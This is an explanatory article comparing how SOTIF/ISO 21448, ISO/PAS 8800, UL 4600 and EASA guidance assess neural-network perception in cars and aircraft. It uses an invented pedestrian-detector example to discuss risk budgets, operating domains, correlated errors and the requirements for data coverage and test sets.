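# How SOTIF, UL 4600 and EASA guidance assess neural perception in safety functions

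## The three regimes and why neural networks do not fit older safety standards

A learned perception component is a trained model, usually a neural network, that turns sensor data into information about the surroundings, such as the location of a pedestrian or a runway. Carmakers build these components into emergency brakes and driverless vehicles, and aircraft manufacturers are developing them for landing guidance and taxiing. When a safety function relies on one, an error can kill someone, so the developer needs a way to show that the component is good enough that someone else can check.

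Three bodies of guidance address this problem. SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality", is the usual name for ISO 21448, an international car standard. UL 4600 is an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, publishes guidance on machine learning. All three exist because older standards for safety software, chiefly ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft, rest on assumptions that do not hold for neural networks.

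A pedestrian detector for automatic braking illustrates the difficulty. The car and figures in this example are invented. A human drives the car on town roads at up to 60 km/h. A camera behind the windscreen takes 20 pictures a second, and a neural network with 30 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts) draws a box around every pedestrian in each picture. The brake controller, which is ordinary hand-written code, then works out whether anyone in a box is in the car's path and brakes if the driver has not. At 60 km/h the car travels about 83 centimetres between pictures.

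### How the older standards earn trust in software

The brake controller fits ISO 26262 well, because the standard deals with hazards that arise when a car's electrical and electronic systems malfunction. Engineers start by listing hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, such as the car failing to brake for a person or braking hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind. They grade each hazard by how severe the injuries would be, how often the situation comes up and how easily the driver could still control it. The grade runs from A to D, with D the strictest, and determines how much rigour all the later work needs. Aviation has a similar scale, the development assurance level, but it runs the other way, with A for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

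Engineers derive requirements from the hazards and refine them until a programmer can implement them. One requirement might read, "When a pedestrian is in the path and the time to collision is below 1.2 seconds, the controller shall command full braking within 100 milliseconds." Time to collision is distance divided by closing speed, so at 10 metres a second the requirement applies when the pedestrian is less than 12 metres away. Every term has a definite meaning, and a tester can check whether the controller complies. Engineers then link each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Code that has no matching requirement is suspect because nobody asked for what it does.

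Tests come from the requirements too, and engineers measure how much of the code those tests execute. Suppose a line of the controller brakes the car if a pedestrian is in the path *and* the time to collision is under 1.2 seconds. One test with both conditions true executes the whole line, and a second, in which the car should not brake, covers the other outcome. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C also requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Here that takes three tests: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. If some code has not run after all the requirement-based tests, the engineers have found a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

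These steps do not produce a failure rate for the software. They support the argument that a developer who has followed them has found and removed the design errors that matter. That argument depends on people being able to specify the system's behaviour explicitly, trace it and verify it with deterministic tests, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

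### Where a neural network breaks the chain

"The detector shall report every pedestrian within 50 metres" resembles the controller's requirement, but nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like. The word has to include someone under an umbrella, someone crouching to tie a shoelace and a child half hidden by a parked van, but exclude the life-size figure on a bus-shelter poster. No programmer could turn that into rules about pixel values, so the developer trains a network on labelled pictures, which then serve as much of the specification. In the terms of Bezzecchi and colleagues, the intended behaviour emerges from training instead of from "shall" statements. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, likewise accepts that engineers may be unable to describe such behaviour fully by passing requirements down from system to component. This makes review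 harder, because a reader can notice that a written requirement omits wheelchairs but cannot check a million pictures for omissions in the same way.

How much this matters depends on the function. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed a lot of computation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed on a way to certify the network within the existing process, at a low level of criticality. This was presumably an easier case than the pedestrian detector, because testers can use a conventional algorithm to get the right answer for any input they choose. They can check the pedestrian detector only against human judgement about pictures.

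Traceability also fails, because training repeatedly adjusts all 30 million weights together to reduce the error across the whole training set. Engineers cannot say which weights detect people in wheelchairs, or which requirement a given weight serves. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from a joint committee of the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, states that the machine produces the low-level design and that nobody can trace that design directly to functional needs.

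Code coverage is close to worthless for the same component. The program that runs a network is short and repeats a few steps, such as multiplying, adding and applying a simple function. Even a blank picture executes practically all of it, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Coarser tracing is still possible, because the developer can record which pictures, labels and training run produced the network in the car, and can consult that record when something goes wrong.

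The remaining mismatch, which gave SOTIF its name, is that a system can behave hazardously without any fault. For example, low evening sun behind a pedestrian can wash out the image so that the output is "no pedestrian", even though the camera is working, the processor computes correctly and the code matches its design. An engineer applying ISO 26262 looks for faults and would find none here. SOTIF calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, and the low sun that turns it into hazardous behaviour a triggering condition. The problem is older than deep learning, since a radar that reports a steel plate in the road as an obstacle has it too. Neural networks make it worse because their developers cannot identify the weaknesses from the design and have to search for them.

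Once training ends and the developer freezes the weights, the detector should give the same boxes for the same picture on the same hardware. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the joint committee, is therefore misleading here when it attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. However, a slightly different picture may give different boxes, and no document lists which changes to the picture matter.

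The older standards are still needed. Bezzecchi and colleagues cite two industry studies that found traditional methods insufficient *on their own*. ISO 26262 still applies to the brake controller and to the hardware that runs the network. In an aircraft, the software that executes a trained network still has to satisfy DO-178C. It remains an open question what should replace the written specification, the trace to code and the coverage figure for the network itself, and SOTIF, UL 4600 and EASA each take a different approach.

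### SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in June 2022, and this first edition is still current. It defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can lie in the specification (for example, it omits wheelchairs) or in performance (the network misses people against low sun). The standard applies to series-production road vehicles, except mopeds, and to driving automation levels 1 to 5. It explicitly includes emergency intervention systems, so the pedestrian detector is in scope.

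SOTIF leaves faults to ISO 26262. It also excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse and established functions such as airbags, for which engineers already have tests they trust. It does cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, so if drivers start reading their phones because the car brakes by itself, the developer has to deal with that.

SOTIF's basic unit of work is the scenario, which describes how a situation unfolds, such as a child stepping out between parked vans on a town street at dusk while the car approaches at 40 km/h with the sun low ahead. The standard divides all scenarios into four areas according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Known hazardous scenarios require the developer to change the design or restrict its use, and then run tests. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder because the developer has to argue that few enough remain, even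 though it cannot list them. The standard covers these two evaluations in separate clauses.

ISO cannot compel anyone to follow the document. Any legal force it has comes from elsewhere, mainly from vehicle approval law. Engineers also disagree about how much SOTIF covers. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), a paper from the engineering society SAE International, judges ISO 26262 and SOTIF insufficient for automation at Levels 3 to 5, although SOTIF's stated scope includes those levels. The two positions are compatible if one reads SOTIF as covering one source of risk in a driverless car, rather than everything needed to justify putting the car on the road.

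SOTIF was also not written around machine learning, and ISO filled part of that gap in December 2024 with a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document it can issue faster and with less consensus than a full standard. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers both the "output insufficiencies" of AI elements, which SOTIF addresses, and the systematic and random hardware errors that ISO 26262 addresses. It also describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to build a convincing safety claim. It focuses on machine learning but omits the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks, which limits its use for detectors built on them. ISO already lists the document as due for revision.

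### UL 4600

UL 4600 starts from the finished argument and works backwards. Underwriters Laboratories, an American non-profit whose standards arm is now UL Standards & Engagement, developed it with Edge Case Research, which specialises in the safety of autonomous systems. Underwriters Laboratories announced the first edition in April 2020 (Underwriters Laboratories, 2020), and a second followed in March 2022. The third edition, which is still the latest, extended the standard to self-driving trucks in March 2023 (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

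UL 4600 requires the developer to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Each claim in the case, such as "The vehicle detects pedestrians reliably enough in rain", needs a supporting argument and evidence. The standard prescribes the topics that the case must address, including machine learning, with long lists of prompts under them. It has no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. According to the scope text of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), its requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case. A developer who chooses a weak safety target can satisfy UL 4600 and still have a weak product, although the target will be written down where an assessor can question it.

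UL 4600 is written for vehicles that operate without human supervision, and it does not cover a driver's vigilance or readiness to take over. The detector, as part of an emergency brake in a human-driven car, is therefore strictly outside its scope, though UL says that parts of the standard may help with less autonomous vehicles. The standard would apply in full if the same camera and network were used in a driverless taxi, where a missed pedestrian matters more because no driver is there to brake first.

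Like SOTIF, UL 4600 is voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer requires it. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to its text, describes it in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* as an umbrella over standards such as ISO 26262. Developers may use those standards in the safety case, but need not.

### EASA's guidance

EASA is the only certifying authority among the three publishers. It can refuse to approve an aircraft, a power that ISO and UL do not have over cars. However, its machine learning guidance is not yet binding. The main text is a 283-page concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which reached Issue 2 in March 2024. EASA states in the foreword that the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance".

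EASA's concept paper is non-binding, but it may become binding in practice on individual projects. When a manufacturer wants approval for something that existing rules did not anticipate, EASA can set a special condition for that product or use a Certification Review Item to record the issue and how the applicant will deal with it. Either can draw on the concept paper. EASA reported in its AI Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023 that it was already applying the concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

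EASA's guidance is organised around numbered objectives. Under DA-03, for example, the applicant defines the parameters of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the machine learning part should work. Under DA-04, the applicant documents the data quality requirements, including those for origin, completeness and representativeness. Many objectives come with an "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's provisional view of what would satisfy them. Together the learning objectives make up learning assurance, the planned activities to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model generalises and is robust enough. EASA warns that current technology may not meet some objectives, and for now it keeps machine learning out of the most critical functions.

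Which objectives apply depends partly on how much authority the system has. A Level 1 system helps a person perceive (1A) or decide (1B), and the person carries out every action. A Level 2 system can select and carry out actions itself, in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) with a person who keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. A Level 3 system has full authority, either with a human safeguarding it (3A) or with no supervision (3B). These levels are separate from the development assurance level, which reflects how bad a failure would be. If applied to road vehicles, the detector and its brake would probably count as Level 2 because the driver can override them, though a driver with one second to react has little real oversight. In the driverless taxi, they would be at Level 3.

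EASA arranges the development work in a W. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements through design to code and back up through tests of each layer. The W joins two Vs. The first runs down from requirements through data preparation to training, then up to verification of the trained model. The second runs down as engineers put the model onto the aircraft's hardware, then up through verification of the installed version and integration with the rest of the system. The second V is there because engineers train the network on powerful computers, and converting it for a small onboard processor can subtly change its outputs.

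EASA will never assess a car's pedestrian detector, so these objectives apply to it only by analogy. The closest aircraft counterpart is a camera system that finds the runway, and the concept paper works through one as a use case.

EASA is drafting formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains draft detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, had not yet been published. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as its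 planned date.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI, and is the last concept paper planned in the roadmap. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on its opening chapters, EASA treats the declared operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability. The applicant cannot show which requirement produced an output, but can show that the output arose within conditions the system was built to handle. This is weaker assurance than traceability, since a network can also be wrong inside its declared domain.

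Applicants will also need an agreed industry method. DO-178C became the normal route for aircraft software because an international committee wrote it and both EASA and the FAA then accepted it. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International hopes to repeat this with a standard numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. Its first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The first ballot in 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the two organisations were then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

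Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is mainly concerned about whether the draft standard will arrive in time to support its rulemaking. The FAA has a more fundamental objection. It thinks the draft puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on the resulting model, and it wants evidence about the deployed system itself, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. DO-178C could rely heavily on process because reviewers could also read the code and trace it to a requirement. Reviewers cannot check a neural network this way, so the FAA's demand is hard to dismiss.

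## Setting the safety requirement and the operating domain

The FAA asks for evidence such as a model's expected error, which leaves open how much error is acceptable. For a pedestrian detector, that depends on how often the car meets a pedestrian and what happens after a miss, so a detection rate such as 99% is not enough to settle it. SOTIF, UL 4600 and EASA all start from the harm that a failure could cause, but they derive the network's requirement in different ways. The developer must also describe the conditions in which the requirement applies, because a detector that is good enough in daylight may be useless on an unlit street.

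### From harm to a budget under SOTIF and UL 4600

Like ISO 26262, SOTIF begins with hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, but it looks for hazards that can arise without a fault. For the pedestrian detector, these include failing to brake because the network missed someone and braking hard because it mistook a shadow for a person. Engineers judge how severe the harm could be and whether the people involved could prevent it. If the risk is not negligible, the developer sets an acceptance criterion, the level of residual risk that the finished function must not exceed. SOTIF has no equivalent of ISO 26262's A to D grades.

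ISO does not supply the figure. A developer can derive one from accident statistics, or from a general principle such as requiring the new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Another common principle is to reduce risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. These principles can lead to different figures for the same car, so the developer has to justify the choice.

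An acceptance criterion often concerns deaths or injuries, which are too rare to count in testing. Engineers therefore work back from harm to the behaviour that causes it:

rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × chance that someone is exposed × chance that nobody prevents the accident × chance that the injury is serious

If developers can estimate the three probabilities, they can calculate the highest acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour. They then set a validation target, such as a number of hours or encounters that the car must complete with no hazardous miss, to show that the function meets the criterion. When the acceptable rate is low, this requires a very large amount of testing.

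Suppose the developer of the invented car sets a budget of one hazardous miss per 10 million hours of driving. A hazardous miss means that a pedestrian is in the car's path and the detector doesn't report them in time for the brake to act. The driver may still prevent the collision. If drivers did so nine times out of ten, the budget would correspond to one collision per 100 million hours. A driverless taxi would need a miss rate ten times lower to achieve the same collision rate.

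Suppose also that the car has 0.1 relevant pedestrian encounters an hour. Ten million hours then contain a million encounters, and the detector may miss the pedestrian in only one of them. This requirement depends on the encounter rate. A delivery car that spends all day in city centres might have one encounter an hour, and the same detector would then produce ten times as many hazardous misses as the budget permits.

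False braking needs a separate criterion, which conflicts with the goal of reducing misses. Engineers can make the detector report fainter evidence of a pedestrian, but it then produces more false boxes as well as fewer misses. The camera takes 72,000 pictures an hour, so even one false box per million pictures would mean one about every 14 hours. The brake controller can filter out some of these by waiting for several detections in a row, but this delays braking.

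UL 4600 lets the developer use the same arithmetic for the driverless taxi. The developer must then defend the chosen level of risk and the assumptions behind it in the safety case, where an assessor can question the encounter rate or the use of an average. For example, a taxi could hit fewer pedestrians overall than human drivers do but more wheelchair users. A single limit for all pedestrians would not reveal this, so the developer would need either separate limits for different groups or an argument that one limit protects them all.

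### EASA's assurance levels and failure probabilities

Aviation already has a scale that links severity to probability. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure condition should occur less than once in a billion flight hours on average. The limit for a "hazardous" condition, which might kill a small number of passengers, is once in 10 million flight hours. Engineers calculate these probabilities from the reliability of the hardware and the input data. For the software, they rely on the development assurance level.

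A neural network does not fit this arrangement well, because it makes some errors even when its developers do everything properly. EASA's concept paper therefore combines an assurance level with measured performance. Objective SA-01 requires a safety assessment that covers the issues specific to machine learning. The aim is for the system to carry no more risk than an equivalent one built with conventional technology.

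The concept paper suggests a sequence of steps for getting from a network's test results to a failure probability. Applied to the pedestrian detector, it would work as follows:

1. Engineers describe the network's inputs and outputs, including any processing before and after it.
2. They list the ways it can fail, such as giving no box, a late box, a box in the wrong place or a box where nobody is standing.
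3. They choose metrics that reflect these failures, and set provisional thresholds.
4. They convert the metrics into a probability for each failure.
5. They add a margin for the generalisation gap, the difference between the error on data already measured and the error on new data. If the measured miss rate is 0.8% and the gap could be 0.2 percentage points, they assume 1%.
6. They recalculate the failure probabilities with that margin.
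7. They work out how later processing changes the result, for instance by combining several pictures.
8. They look for conditions in which errors are unusually common, and restrict or redesign the system to deal with them.
9. They write the resulting safety requirements.

If the margin in step 5 is too large, the applicant can constrain the training further to get a tighter bound, or change the system around the network. The resulting probability is still less well founded than a failure rate for a mechanical part. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more investigation.

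EASA also asks applicants to list the sources of uncertainty and sort them into two types. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, for example when a training set has too few wheelchairs, and more data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as camera noise at night or inconsistent labels, and some of it remains however much data the developer collects. Where the safety assessment must be quantitative, applicants have to allow for the remaining uncertainty conservatively.

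EASA does not yet accept neural networks in the most critical functions, however well they perform. For supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, it will initially accept no machine learning constituent that contains items at level A or B. A constituent is the trained model together with the software and hardware grouped around it. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, EASA will accept only level D. It explains that it has limited operational experience with its guidance, and that applicants do not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. The methods for unsupervised learning are even less mature, particularly those for calculating generalisation bounds.

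Aviation engineers can sometimes develop an item to a lower level because an independent item performs the same function. EASA does not allow this for items inside a machine learning constituent, so applicants cannot avoid the limit by adding a backup. By analogy, the pedestrian detector would probably be too critical for the limit, because a miss could kill one person. That is closest to aviation's "hazardous" category, which normally leads to level B. EASA would then refuse the detector at first, even if it met its budget of one hazardous miss per 10 million hours.

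It is unclear whether EASA's newer drafts keep the limit at these levels. EASA's September 2026 conference paper describes Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 but does not specify which levels either would allow.

Proposed Issue 03 appears to relax the rule on reductions. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that an AI system could receive a one-level reduction if the applicant shows that it makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions. If the ban on level B remains, the reduction could still allow some functions that the ban would otherwise exclude.

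### Why the average error per picture is a poor requirement

Step 7, in which engineers combine several pictures, can make a detector look far safer than it is. Suppose the pedestrian detector gets ten pictures before the car must brake. At 20 pictures a second, that is half a second, in which a car at 60 km/h travels about 8 metres. Suppose also that the network misses a pedestrian in 1% of pictures, and that one detection is enough to trigger the brake.

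If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten pictures would be 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. The detector would easily meet the budget of 1 in 10⁶, since even three independent pictures would be enough.

The misses are not independent, though, because the pictures are 50 milliseconds apart and show the same person in the same coat against the same background. If low sun hides the pedestrian in one picture, it will probably hide them in the next nine. Suppose such a trigger makes the network miss the pedestrian in every picture of 1 encounter in 10,000. The detector then misses 100 pedestrians per million encounters, a hundred times the budget.

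The average error per picture rises only from 1% to 1.01%, a difference that an engineer could easily attribute to chance. A weaker trigger can also exceed the budget. The last row of the table assumes that the network misses half the pictures in 1% of encounters and about 0.5% of pictures in the rest, with independent misses within each group.

| Pattern of misses | Average share of pictures missed | Pedestrians missed in all ten pictures, per million encounters | Compared with the budget |
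|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses in every encounter | 1.00% | Practically none | Far below |
| The same, plus a trigger that blinds all ten pictures in 1 of 10,000 encounters | 1.01% | 100 | 100 times over |
| Half the pictures missed in 1% of encounters, about 0.5% in the rest | 1.00% | About 10 | About 10 times over |

More training on ordinary pictures would not solve this. If the developer cut the everyday miss rate from 1% to 0.1% but did not address the strong trigger, the detector would still miss 100 pedestrians per million encounters. The requirement should therefore limit misses per encounter, and the developer should check it separately for conditions that may affect many pictures in a row. EASA's concept paper similarly notes that the errors in its suggested calculation are averages, and that applicants should take this into account.

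Adding another sensor helps only if it fails at different times from the first. A second camera beside the first would be blinded by the same sun. A radar that missed 1 in 100 of the pedestrians hidden by the sun would reduce the rate to one per million encounters, which just meets the requirement, provided nothing made both sensors fail together. For duplicated functions in aircraft, EASA likewise expects applicants to check that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors.

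### Describing the operating domain

A limit of one miss per million encounters is incomplete until the developer defines which encounters count. Car engineers usually define them with an operational design domain (ODD), which lists conditions such as road types, speeds, weather and lighting. They then build test scenarios within those conditions.

EASA describes operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain (OD) covers the conditions in which the whole system has to work. The applicant defines it in the concept of operations, a document that describes who uses the system, for what tasks and in what circumstances. The operational design domain (ODD), in EASA's usage, applies to the machine learning constituent and is more detailed. It can include properties of the sensor data, such as image contrast or blur caused by vibration. Under objective DA-03, the applicant traces the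 ODD parameters to the corresponding OD parameters, where these exist.

The ranges in the two layers need not match. For the pedestrian detector, the OD might include all town roads by day and night. If the developer has too few images of unlit streets, it could restrict the network's ODD to lit streets. The car will still drive on unlit streets, so the developer has to specify what happens there. EASA expects the constituent to keep delivering the intended behaviour when an input is outside the ODD but inside the OD, which here might mean relying on radar. Outside the OD, the function is no longer available, and the system needs alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe.

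The ODD is occasionally wider than the OD. For example, a developer might train the network on pictures darker than any the car should encounter, to improve its performance near the limit. Listing a minimum and maximum for each parameter is not enough, because the ranges can depend on one another. The domain might include speeds up to 60 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in heavy rain.

Developers still need a method for getting from one layer to the other. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), proposes one based on documents that EASA already expects. Engineers write the concept of operations, define the OD and break the system's function down into smaller functions. They then derive the constituent's ODD from all three and examine what these documents imply for the constituent's architecture.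 The paper demonstrates the method on a collision-avoidance system. One advantage is that each limit in the ODD has a recorded reason, which an assessor can examine.

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) start from data instead of scenarios in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. They describe a domain by its parameters, the permitted range of each and, where relevant, how often different values occur. The parameters cover the environment, the operation of the aircraft and the health of the system, including whether it must operate with a failed sensor. Each input is then a point inside or outside a multidimensional region. The work is one of the foundations of the planned ED-324/ARP6983 standard.

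Their example is a model for use during take-off, with an operating domain defined by only two parameters, speed and altitude. The constituent has to work at speeds from zero to Mach 0.4 and at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so the model's domain starts at sea level. Some other part of the constituent therefore has to handle take-offs below sea level, which are within the constituent's domain but outside the model's.

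The example also shows how a domain can be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers meant to include them, the specification lacks a requirement, and the omission may become apparent only in service. The actual operating domain would then extend to perhaps Mach 0.5.

Kaakai and colleagues sort data by their position in this region, because different positions call for different checks:

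- **Nominal** data lie in the interior of the domain.
- **Edge cases** lie on its boundary, with one parameter at its limit.
- **Feasible corner cases** lie where limits meet, such as the highest permitted speed at the lowest permitted altitude.
- **Outliers** lie outside the domain.
- **Inliers** are errors that look like nominal data, such as an altitude in metres that someone has recorded as feet.
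- **Novelties** lie inside the domain as written, but would lie outside it if the developer had included a missing parameter.

Kaakai and colleagues argue that aviation cannot simply adopt the car industry's guidance, because aviation has different regulators, stricter assurance requirements and its own established engineering practices. These differences mostly explain why car standards would be hard to fit into aircraft certification. They do not show that scenarios are a worse way to describe a domain, and Kaakai and colleagues suggest that their data categories could work in other industries.

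A developer can use a list of parameter ranges to check whether the training data include examples from each part of the domain, which a collection of scenarios does not allow by itself. A scenario adds the timing of events, such as how long a parked van hides a child before the child steps out. The pedestrian detector needs both, because its training data are pictures but its safety requirement concerns whole encounters.

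A data-centric domain is much easier to define for speed and altitude than for camera images. In the take-off example, two numbers specify a point, but an image contains millions of pixel values, and no range of those values corresponds to "a pedestrian in rain". EASA accepts that engineers will have to define some parameters by their meaning, particularly in computer vision, and expects experts to review whether the list of parameters is complete and correct.

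Low sun shows how difficult that review can be. Suppose the detector's ODD includes average image brightness but not the angle between the sun and the camera. An image with the sun behind a pedestrian could have ordinary average brightness and satisfy every limit in the ODD. It would be a novelty in Kaakai and colleagues' sense, but the developer would have no reason to treat it differently from other images until someone noticed that the sun's position mattered.

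## Arguing that the data cover the operating domain

If the ODD leaves out the position of the sun, the developer is unlikely to plan for it when collecting pictures, and the network may never learn to cope with it. The developer also needs to show that the data cover the whole ODD. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper sets objectives for this, from written requirements for the data to a final check of the data sets.

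### Requirements, collection and labels

The data quality requirements under objective DA-04 address accuracy and resolution, the labelling process, protection against corruption, and the separation between training and test data. They also address completeness (whether the data cover every part of the ODD) and representativeness (whether conditions occur in the data in the same proportions as in operation).

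Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Suppose the developer of the pedestrian detector collects labelled pictures from 100,000 encounters. The low-sun trigger that blinds the detector occurs in 1 of 10,000 encounters, so a representative collection would contain only about ten such encounters. The developer could add 5,000 more to give the network more to learn from. Low-sun encounters would then make up nearly 5% of the total, so the average miss rate on the data would no longer match the rate on the road. Weighting each condition by its real frequency corrects for this, but only if the developer knows that frequency.

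EASA's Objective DM-01 requires the applicant to identify data sources and collect data in line with the ODD. If relevant encounters occur 0.1 times an hour, collecting 100,000 of them through ordinary driving would take a million hours. The developer will therefore probably send cars to busy streets, stage encounters or buy recordings, each of which changes how often different situations appear in the data. EASA also warns about errors that come from relying on a single source, or from using one camera in development and another in operation. For example, a prototype camera might handle glare better than the one in the production car.

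Annotators then draw the boxes from which the network will learn (DM-02). The applicant must write and review the annotators' instructions, and must set the quality requirements even if a contractor does the labelling. The instructions cover cases that "report every pedestrian" leaves unclear, such as whether to box a person sitting in a doorway or a reflection in a shop window.

Label errors matter most in the test data, where the labels determine what counts as a miss. If annotators overlook the pedestrian in 1 of 1,000 encounters, a test set of 100,000 encounters will contain 100 wrong labels. If the network also overlooks those pedestrians, the test will record its output as correct. The budget of one miss per million encounters allows only 0.1 misses in a set of this size, so there would be a thousand times more label errors than allowed misses. A second annotator will tend to overlook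 the same pedestrians, because both will struggle to see a dark figure against a dark wall. Letting annotators play the video forward until the person becomes visible helps more.

Software can also look for label errors. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of a two-year project that EASA commissioned from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The consortium tried Cleanlab, a tool that flags pictures where a trained model confidently predicts a different label, on photographs of damaged aircraft. Cleanlab flagged three pictures, but in all three the label was right and the model had missed damage. The result is unreliable because the consortium ran the tool on pictures used in the model's training. A fair trial required retraining the model several times, each time holding back different pictures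 for the tool to check, and the consortium did not have time.

The applicant also has to document how it cleans and reformats the data (DM-03 and DM-04), and every operation must be reproducible. Cleaning can remove important examples. A filter that discards overexposed pictures as faulty, for instance, would delete most of the low-sun encounters.

### Keeping the test data separate

Objective DM-06 requires three data sets. The developer uses the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare versions of the network, and the test set to measure the chosen version. In safety-related applications, EASA expects the test set to share no data points with the other two.

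This rule is too weak for video if a "data point" means a single picture. Suppose the developer randomly assigns each picture, with an 80% chance of it going into the training set, and a test picture has nine others from the same encounter, all taken within half a second of it. The chance that none of the nine is in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about 1 in 2 million. Almost every test picture would therefore have a near-copy in the training data, and the network could score well by memorizing it. The developer should instead assign whole encounters to one set or another, and preferably whole streets and days.

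Near-duplicates also make a data set look larger than it is. In the MLEAP project's aircraft photographs, Cleanlab flagged 143 of the 3,659 training pictures of dents as near-duplicates.

A test set can lose its independence if its results influence training. For example, a detector may fail on wheelchairs in the test, and the developer may respond by adding wheelchairs to the training data. EASA notes that such an iteration may invalidate the test set, and the applicant may then need a new one.

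### Counting cells and pairs

Objective DM-07 covers data verification. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the input space into hypercubes, which are boxes with one dimension for each ODD parameter, and counting the data points in each. For example, five bands of light and five of rain give 25 boxes, and one of them, such as "dusk, heavy rain", might be empty.

The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with five bands each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625 boxes, so a million pictures could not fill them all even if each fell into a different box. The ten parameters form only 45 pairs, however, and each pair has 25 combinations of bands, for a total of 1,125 combinations.

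| What the developer counts | Number of combinations | Average pictures in each, from 1 million | Average encounters in each, from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 50 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Pairs of values | 1,125 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Triples of values | 15,000 | 8,000 | 800 |
| Complete boxes | 9,765,625 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Under objective LM-16, EASA anticipates that the applicant will evaluate the trained model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". Judging from the table, the likely reason is that pairs are the smallest combinations that reveal interactions, and a developer can realistically cover them. Conventional software testing uses the same idea because many failures depend on only one or two settings. It is less clear whether neural networks fail in the same way.

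Checking pairs of attributes can reveal gaps that are missed when each attribute is checked separately. MLEAP searched recordings of air traffic control speech for under-represented combinations and found too few women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents. The same search did not flag women or any of these accents on their own.

Some dangerous combinations involve three parameters, such as a low evening sun, a car heading west and a pedestrian straight ahead. The data might contain all three pairs of these conditions: low sun with a pedestrian ahead on a northbound road, low sun on a westbound road with the pedestrian off to one side, and a pedestrian ahead on a westbound road at noon. There would still be no image of a pedestrian in front of the sun. With an average of 800 encounters per triple, this developer could also check triples, at least for parameters it suspects of interacting.

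Covering every pair is also easy unless the developer sets a minimum number of pictures per pair. Each picture has one value for every parameter, so it covers 45 pairs. A few dozen carefully chosen pictures could cover all 1,125 pairs, but would be far too few to measure performance.

### Covering the complete boxes

A stricter approach is to require data in every box that matters. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for this. Engineers combine related parameters where they can, work out how the remaining ones depend on each other, and exclude combinations that are impossible or harmless. They then divide what is left into boxes and run new scenarios until every box contains at least one data point.

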